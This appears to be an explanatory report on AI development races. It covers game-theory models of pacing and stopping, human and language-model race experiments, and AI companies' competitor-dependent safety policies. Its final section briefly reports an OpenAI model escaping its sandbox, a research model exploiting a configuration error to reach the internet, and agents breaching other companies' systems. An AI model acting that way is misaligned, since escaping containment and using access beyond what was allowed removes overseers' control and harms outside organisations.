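The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about profit, yet they can sometimes sustain pacing without outside enforcement. Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a share of the maximum speed of development. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's profit at a rate β. In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

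Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race forever, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they face the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow only at g(α − β), without any danger. With a discount rate of r, a profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at a rate h under a hazard λ is worth 1/(r − h + λ). The two options are therefore worth

Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

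Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, this lower cutoff is 2% a year. Racing makes profits grow by 4% a year instead of 2%, so a hazard of 2% a year cancels the gain.

Below the lower cutoff, no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing. By racing, a firm can always guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced. If its rival paces instead, the firm faces the same danger, because danger depends only on the frontier, and it earns at least as much, because its rival is behind.

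Fudenberg and Koh also find an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, above which a firm would slow down even if its rival always raced. A firm slightly ahead that paces for a moment avoids the hazard but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so β doesn't affect this cutoff. If α is 10% and β is 6%, the upper cutoff is 5% a year. The table uses these values and a discount rate of 10%.

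| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 | Only pacing |

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, or three percentage points here. The more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range of risks at which both can get stuck in a race that neither wants. A firm does not gain by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that pauses until its racing rival catches up, then resumes racing, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

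The firms can sustain pacing in this region if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A firm that carries out the threat also exposes itself to disaster, so wrongly accusing a rival of speeding up could do great harm.

The result may be far from safe even if the firms follow their own interests perfectly. At a hazard of 1.9% a year, the two firms in the example race, and the probability of a disaster within 20 years is 32%. They accept this risk because they count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would pace more readily. The cutoffs are also proportional to how fast capability raises profits. If joint racing raised profits by 40% a year instead of 4%, the lower cutoff would be 20% a year, although the model would then need a discount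 rate above 40%. Cooperation can be dangerous too, because in the middle region sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns developing past the threshold than by pacing.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because pacing then reduces growth by less. If g rises to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall to 1% and 2.5%.

Firms that wait too long to start pacing may never do so. If both are above the threshold, they must pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 3%, the two firms in the example would wait up to 2.6 years, but would race if safety needed longer. If one firm is ahead, its rival keeps racing until it draws level, so the leader has to give up its lead before the two can pace together.

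### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies have internal models that the public has not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals cannot see the model, and it creates no profit or danger, until it is deployed.

A firm that secretly develops at full speed while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. With g at 0.5 and a lag L of one year, the lead is half a year of full-speed development. The rival then races too, but it cannot catch up, so the cheating firm keeps its higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive. With the numbers used above, the formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

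| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |
| 4% | 12.5 years |
| 5% or more | Pacing works at any lag |

A lag of several months is therefore a problem only near the lower cutoff in this example. But pacing can survive long lags here only because capability raises profits slowly. If all the annual rates were ten times as high, the longest lag it could survive would be a tenth as long. At a hazard of 25% a year, for instance, pacing would break down once firms could hide their models for more than about three months. An outside evaluator who reported on internal models could shorten the time firms can hide them. This would help in the middle region but not below the lower cutoff, where firms prefer racing even with full information.

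### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, where only further development is dangerous, a firm that stops can never resume. A firm compares the hazard with the proportional increase in its profit from advancing a little further while its rival stands still. Two firms that are level with each other stop no later than the point where

proportional gain from advancing ≤ hazard rate.

For instance, a firm continues development if doing so would raise profits at a rate of 30% a year and the hazard is 20% a year.

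In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year, while better technology raises the market's value at a rate of 30% a year. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after 1.0 years, when the hazard reaches 30% a year and the probability that a disaster has occurred is 22%. If the more advanced firm instead gets a larger share, so that pulling ahead raises profit at a total rate of 80% a year, the firms may continue for 3.5 years, until the hazard reaches 80% a year. The probability of a disaster by then is 78%. The firms gain nothing jointly from the additional risk, because neither firm's share grows if both advance.

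The rivals eventually stop, because each can see what the other does. A firm that stops at the limit knows that its rival will notice and stop too, since continuing is no longer in the rival's interest even when the other firm has stopped.

This reasoning weakens if firms learn of a stop only after a delay. The first to stop then falls behind, while its rival continues to endanger both. With constant rates, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if firms detect a stop at a rate below

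rα / (λ − α + β).

In an example with r at 10%, α at 50%, β at 25% and λ at 100% a year, this means an average delay of more than 15 years. Stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so slow detection makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer to stop second and gain ground in the meantime. If detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

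The stopping rule also changes if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. A firm then stops if its gain is below the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by r + λ. Suppose r is 10% and the hazard is rising by two percentage points a year. At a hazard of 10%, a firm stops if its gain is below 10%, but at a hazard of 30% it stops only if its gain is below 5%. A firm in greater danger has less future profit to protect, so it may keep going where a safer one would stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard still encourages restraint, because safety eventually catches up with existing systems.

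### A rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, however great the danger. Neither firm knows the other's type. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The paper expresses trust as odds, converted to probabilities below.

The example uses the same rates as before and measures payoffs in years of current profit. If both firms stop, each gets 10. If both race forever, each gets 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74, so wrongly trusting the rival leaves it 0.44 worse off than racing.

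The firms could agree to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has really stopped. If detection takes two years on average, checking first costs a firm 4.5 if its rival did stop, because the firm keeps the danger alive while it waits. If the rival never stops, checking first saves the firm 0.44. With trust p, both firms keep the agreement if

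p × 4.5 ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44,

which requires p to be at least 8.7%.

Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope its rival notices and follows. This requires enough trust in the rival to justify falling behind in the meantime. The table shows how the two requirements change with the speed of detection, and what happens if trust is 8.3%.

| Average detection delay | Trust needed for an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first | Equilibrium if trust is 8.3% |
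|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Stopping together or racing |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Only racing |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Only racing |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

If trust is too low for the firms to stop together on an agreed date or for either to stop first, they race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact willing to stop. The firms can therefore race at a reckless rival's pace merely because they suspect one exists. If trust is high enough for an agreed date but too low for either firm to stop first, stopping together and racing are both equilibria.

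If trust is high enough for a firm to stop first, there is some chance that two willing firms will eventually stop racing. The probability that they race forever is at most the square of the ratio of required odds to actual odds. If the actual odds are twice the required odds, that limit is 25%. In the last row of the table, where trust is barely above the requirement, it is still 90%.

The table also shows why faster monitoring can first hurt and then help. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by checking on its rival before it stops, so more firms are tempted to check. At 8.3% trust, this means an agreed stopping date no longer works once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years. Faster detection also means that a willing rival follows sooner, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the delay falls below about seven months. Between these two delays, the firms race, although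 slower monitoring would have given them a chance of stopping together.

The required trust is so low because the example assumes a hazard of 100% a year, which makes even a small chance of stopping together very valuable. With a hazard of 12% a year, a detection delay of one year, and the profit and discount rates from the pacing example, developers race in every equilibrium if trust is below 40%. At that hazard, faster monitoring could do harm only if detection took more than about five years on average. When the danger is less extreme, distrust is therefore a bigger obstacle, and the harm from faster monitoring looks more like a special case.

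### More firms, unequal caution and new entrants

All these models have two players. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping extends to more firms if everyone can see who has stopped. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it, and the last firm still racing prefers to stop once all the others have. The lower cutoff for pacing should also have a counterpart with more firms, because a firm that races alone can still secure the value of racing. But distrust grows with the number of rivals, because the danger remains if even one firm continues. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing is 80% with one rival and 33% with five.

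The models also mostly assume that the players estimate the danger equally and care about it equally. Fudenberg and Koh relax part of this assumption by letting profits differ between firms. If the firms rely on the threat of endless racing, each must prefer permanent pacing to mutual racing, so the firm with the most to gain from racing determines whether pacing lasts. Different risk estimates should have a similar effect. If both firms have a lower cutoff of 2% but one believes the hazard is half its true size, that firm will pace only if the true hazard is at least 4%. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that expects too small a cost accelerates whatever its rival does, and the rival then does best to accelerate too. The least cautious developer should therefore still set the pace in these models. A cautious leader may slow down anyway if the hazard is above its upper cutoff,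 but its restraint no longer holds back the frontier once a racing rival has overtaken it.

New entrants would make a permanent stop harder to sustain than pacing, because firms that have stopped for good cannot threaten to resume if a newcomer overtakes them, while firms that are pacing can still speed up. In the pacing model, a newcomer that is behind adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. But it takes some of the other firms' profits, and the arrangement lasts only if the newcomer also paces once it has caught up. Open-weight models were only months behind the frontier in early 2026, so the leaders might have little time to find out whether a newcomer will pace.

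## How people and language models behave in race experiments

The models described so far mostly assume that each developer works out its best reply to the others. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people in a race behave that way. These experiments grew out of a model with less demanding assumptions.

### Which strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when players copy others who earn more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a race that takes W rounds of safe development. Safety precautions reduce a developer's earnings in every round. A developer that skips them avoids this loss and works s times as fast, so it finishes after W/s rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize, B, which developers split if they finish together. A developer that always cuts corners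 has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also earns nothing in any round in which monitoring catches it.

If the race is short enough that only the prize matters, two safe developers each earn 0.5 per round, in units of B/W. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one earns s(1 − p) and the safe one earns nothing. Two unsafe developers each earn s(1 − p)/2. The table uses s = 1.5.

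| Risk of a setback, p | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 | Unsafe |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Safe |

Developers are better off if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% here. But safety spreads only if it also pays in a population where half the developers are unsafe. The condition is

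1/2 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78% here. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads although everyone would earn more without it. The row for 60% is a prisoner's dilemma. The row for 70% is an assurance game, but a safe developer earns nothing whenever it meets an unsafe one, so safety still loses out.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm below 33%, because the racers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. That conclusion is based only on the racers' payoffs, so it would not hold if setbacks also did serious harm to outsiders.

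Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a short race, it does no better than unconditional safety, because the unsafe rival is half a step ahead by the time it responds and keeps that lead. In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize. Safe strategies then prevail at a 60% risk, and if monitoring is weak, the conditional strategy protects safety better than unconditional safety does.

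### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into an online game played for money. They paired participants at random, with each playing a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

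The only drawback of Unsafe was the risk of a setback at the end, in which the winner lost every point from the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none. The table shows the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
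|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, there is no dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, these two strategies form an assurance game. But players can also mix their choices, and a single Unsafe choice is enough to undermine mutual restraint. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once puts a player half a step ahead, which wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player's risk is only 10%, and their expected payoff rises from 59 to 99.

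Fernández Domingos and Han had committed in advance to testing two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time after the first round. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble participants picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

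A third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%.

### The rival's last move and the player's position

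After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. When a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). After both had chosen Safe, each step further ahead multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 0.74 (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048).

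In the regression, the effect of position can also depend on what both players did in the previous round. The next table converts the coefficients into probabilities of choosing Unsafe, assuming a 50% probability for a player who is level with the opponent after both chose Safe.

| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
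| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

An Unsafe choice by the rival raises the probability that a player chooses Unsafe in every column, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Position has a smaller effect, and its direction depends on the player's last choice. Players who have just been careful take more risks when they are behind, but players who have just chosen Unsafe take more when they are ahead. The evidence for the first pattern is fragile, because the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.11 if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. The paper's title therefore claims more about falling behind than the data support.

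The finding about rivals is firmer, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's move is only 0.28 and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). Because players were paired at random, the two in a pair are unlikely to have been similar from the start, so the baseline may itself reflect earlier imitation. Still, the evidence that both players in a pair tend to come to play Unsafe is stronger than the evidence that any one Unsafe choice causes the next.

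These results suggest that a developer can set the pace without having an unusual taste for risk. A cautious player may speed up because the rival did, and the rival may then take this as a reason to continue. A player who chooses Unsafe can therefore speed up a race even when both players would have been careful with other partners. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety because of its rival's enmity, not its own.

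Temperament may still matter. A single choice among gambles is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk and could have missed a real effect. People who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they had a position or a rival's move to react to, also tended to choose it more often later. This suggests a lasting difference between people that the gambles did not capture. The players also saw their exact risk on the screen, so the experiment leaves out the differences in risk estimates that drive the unilateralist's curse.

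The setting differs from AI development in other ways. The prize was 100 points, worth £2. The setback hurt only the winner, so a player could stay safe by finishing second, but finishing second would not protect an AI developer from a shared disaster. People might take fewer risks if a setback also hurt others, or more if finishing second offered no safety. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which participants often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, but those contests seldom involved repeated choices between speed and safety.

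Fernández Domingos and Han also compare the results with an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When players reliably adopt whichever strategy earns more, the model predicts Unsafe play about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model fits the much flatter human pattern only when players are very unreliable at adopting the better strategy. At the best fit, a player comparing two strategies whose earnings differ by 50 points adopts the better one only 62% of the time. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

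### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human participants with seven language models, each playing the same game against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column gives the information that best predicted a player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
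|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices, unlike people's, depended very little on what its rival did. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Among pairs that always make the same choice, this also maximizes their joint payoff. The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the maximum risk rose, as the theory predicts. People did not do this when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%.

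People also varied far more from one another than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races without specifying the groups in advance and found 11 patterns of play. People used all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. A company that lets copies of one model make many decisions could therefore get the same response to competition each time, whether cautious or reckless.

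Attitude to risk mattered much more for the models, whose attitudes Pham and colleagues assigned, than for people. They told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had preferred before the game. This contrast does not show that models have more stable attitudes to risk, because an instruction in every prompt is a much stronger influence than a preference someone revealed once.

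Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, but only with the two smallest OpenAI models.

| Players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily more reckless as the group grew, although the race models of Armstrong and colleagues mostly predict less safety with more teams. The experiment is a poor test of that prediction because it included only ten races for each combination of language model, risk level and group size, and because adding players also changed the payoffs. When everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-player race.

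The results for position were again mixed. Without instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With bold instructions, the figures were 63% and 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the bold players were in the lead because they chose Unsafe more often, rather than the reverse. The human data have the same problem, because positions were not assigned at random there either.

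It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not compared with people. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. When they changed the story around the game but kept the game itself the same, the model's rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33%. The larger models may understand the game better, but their choices could still depend on the wording, including the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". Since each model played only against itself, the two-player results do not show how a cautious model would respond to a reckless rival.

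### Simulation games

Simulation games are more realistic but give researchers less control. Participants play companies and governments in a developing scenario, and they can negotiate, threaten or mislead each other, which a choice between two buttons does not allow. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri apply this method to AI in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). Such games can reveal moves that a modeler has not thought of. They are less suited to measuring how much one factor matters, because many things change between games and the organizers' assumptions shape the scenario.

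### A measured race in structural biology

Structural biologists compete to be the first to publish the shape of a protein. The quality of their work is unusually easy to compare because the Protein Data Bank, a public repository, records objective quality measures for each structure. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these records to study how competition affects research when real careers are at stake.

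In their model, scientists first decide whether to take on a project and then how long to work on it. More time improves the result but gives rivals a chance to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do them worst. A small example, which is not Hill and Stein's own, shows the trade-off. Let a project's quality after t years be 1 − e^(−t), and let rivals publish first at a rate of h a year. A scientist whom a rival beats publishes immediately and gets a share S of the usual reward. Waiting improves quality at a rate of e^(−t) but puts 1 − S of the project's value at risk at a rate of h. The scientist stops when the two are equal:

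e^(−t) = h(1 − S)(1 − e^(−t)), which gives a quality of 1 / (1 + h(1 − S)).

Suppose each rival adds 0.25 a year to h.

| Second-mover share, S | Quality with one rival | Quality with four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95%, after 3.0 years | 83%, after 1.8 years |
| 0 | 80%, after 1.6 years | 50%, after 0.7 years |

The data match the direction of the prediction. Hill and Stein find that structures with greater scientific potential draw more competition, and that teams complete them faster but at lower quality. The pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs make them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that competition lowers quality, and not just that important proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the repository opened in 1971.

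The comparison with AI is limited because other scientists can redo a poor protein structure later, but the damage from an AI disaster may be irreparable. Scientists also have less reason to be careful than AI developers, because a badly measured protein threatens its author less than an unsafe AI system could threaten its developer.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, find that the winners of these races for scientific priority get more attention, but losing teams are only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. Competition therefore seems to reduce quality even when the runner-up keeps much of the reward, and the example suggests that quality would fall further if the winner took everything.

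## How AI companies and governments have acted under competitive pressure

Players in the race experiment chose Unsafe more often after a rival had done so. Some AI companies have stated in their safety policies that they may also adjust to what competitors do.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that approach and added commitments that depend on competitors.

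Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the more careful companies could then no longer carry out research on safety. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

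The threshold model's claim that the most risk-tolerant developer sets the pace holds only if that developer is also close to the frontier. In June 2026, a pause by Anthropic alone would have left the lead to OpenAI, whose safety grade was only slightly lower. DeepSeek and xAI, which got an F, could have set the pace only if several leading companies had paused for most of a year. A company that pauses training can still study its existing models, so it would lose more safety research the longer the pause lasted.

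The current policy contains three promises about competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress has doubled and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The last row of the table describes a case that the promises do not cover.

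| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| All competitors near this level have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
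| Close race with a careless competitor | Nothing specific | It would "strongly consider" a pause |

In the race models, the pressure to cut safety is strongest in close races, which is where Anthropic has promised least. If every developer made the second promise, the result would be an assurance game. Strong safeguards everywhere would be stable, but so would weak ones, because each developer would still be waiting for evidence about the others.

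Anthropic may already have reached the level at which the first two promises could apply. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The low end of that range would be well short of a doubling. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold. Anthropic said in November that it would publish its own analysis.

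Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it might not have to delay anything. A clear lead would be hard to demonstrate because OpenAI's best public model scored about the same in June, and strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk would be just as hard to find. The most likely situation is therefore the one in the last row, where Anthropic uses its own judgment to decide whether to delay.

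In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might lower its safety requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

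The condition about overall risk is stricter than it may seem. Suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a shared disaster, and OpenAI's own system would add an independent risk of 5% with full safeguards or 10% with weaker ones. The total risk is then 24% with full safeguards and 28% with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards adds four percentage points, compared with five if the rival did not exist, so the rival's recklessness is a poor justification for doing it. The justification is stronger for misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards may prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from the rival's model.

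The two companies also differ in when they act. OpenAI's clause requires it to first confirm that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment in advance, writing that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped similar pledges, so each company can now point to others that have done the same.

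Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. A pledge that a company would drop under pressure offers little protection, but outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic kept its earlier commitments. It will be much harder for them to check whether Anthropic correctly judged that it had lost a significant lead.

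### What it costs to pause alone

OpenAI slowed down on its own twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's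 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A developer can therefore slow down alone, at least briefly. The pause was so short that its effect on the developer's competitive position is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier as a whole advances 14 points a year. At that rate, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points, slightly more than the 0.3-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in June, so a company could in principle lose the lead by pausing that long. But the range of plausible scores for each model spans at least nine points, and a pause would have to last almost eight months to have an effect that large.

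Rankings and revenue in the following weeks would also be weak evidence, because they depend mainly on models that a company trained earlier. A rival's release in those weeks would usually reflect months of previous work. To estimate OpenAI's losses from a pause, we would need to know what it would have built and sold otherwise.

The pause may also have been in OpenAI's own interest. In Gan's calibrated scenario, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, or about 3% for an 11-day delay. OpenAI could plausibly have expected to reduce the hazard by that much by finding escape routes in its own systems. It also bore part of the risk itself. The company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In November, California sued it, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of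 control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The best known is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A developer has a selfish reason to pause when its own system is breaking into other companies' computers. It has less selfish reason to pause to reduce a shared danger, because it would bear all the losses from the delay while everyone shared the benefit. The September pause is little evidence of whether OpenAI or any other developer would pause in that case.

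It also shows that rivals might not be able to observe each other well. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23. A competitor relying on public statements could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still holding back, twice as long as the pause itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such delays can make continuing in secret more attractive and stopping first harder.

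### Asking everyone to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not call for an immediate slowdown.

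The signatories include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". All comments were personal and did not necessarily reflect the companies' views.

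Common knowledge could help developers in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also sign, just as it could make remarks like those at Davos, so a signature is weak evidence that the company would hold back if its rivals did.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival would hold back if others did. A willing rival would sign a statement with 90% probability, and an unwilling one with 80%. If the rival signs, the developer should raise its estimate only to 43%, which is below the one-half needed for restraint in the earlier example. If the rival instead takes a more demanding step, such as admitting inspectors, which 60% of willing rivals and 10% of unwilling ones would take, the estimate rises to 80%.

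On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators access to the company similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day.

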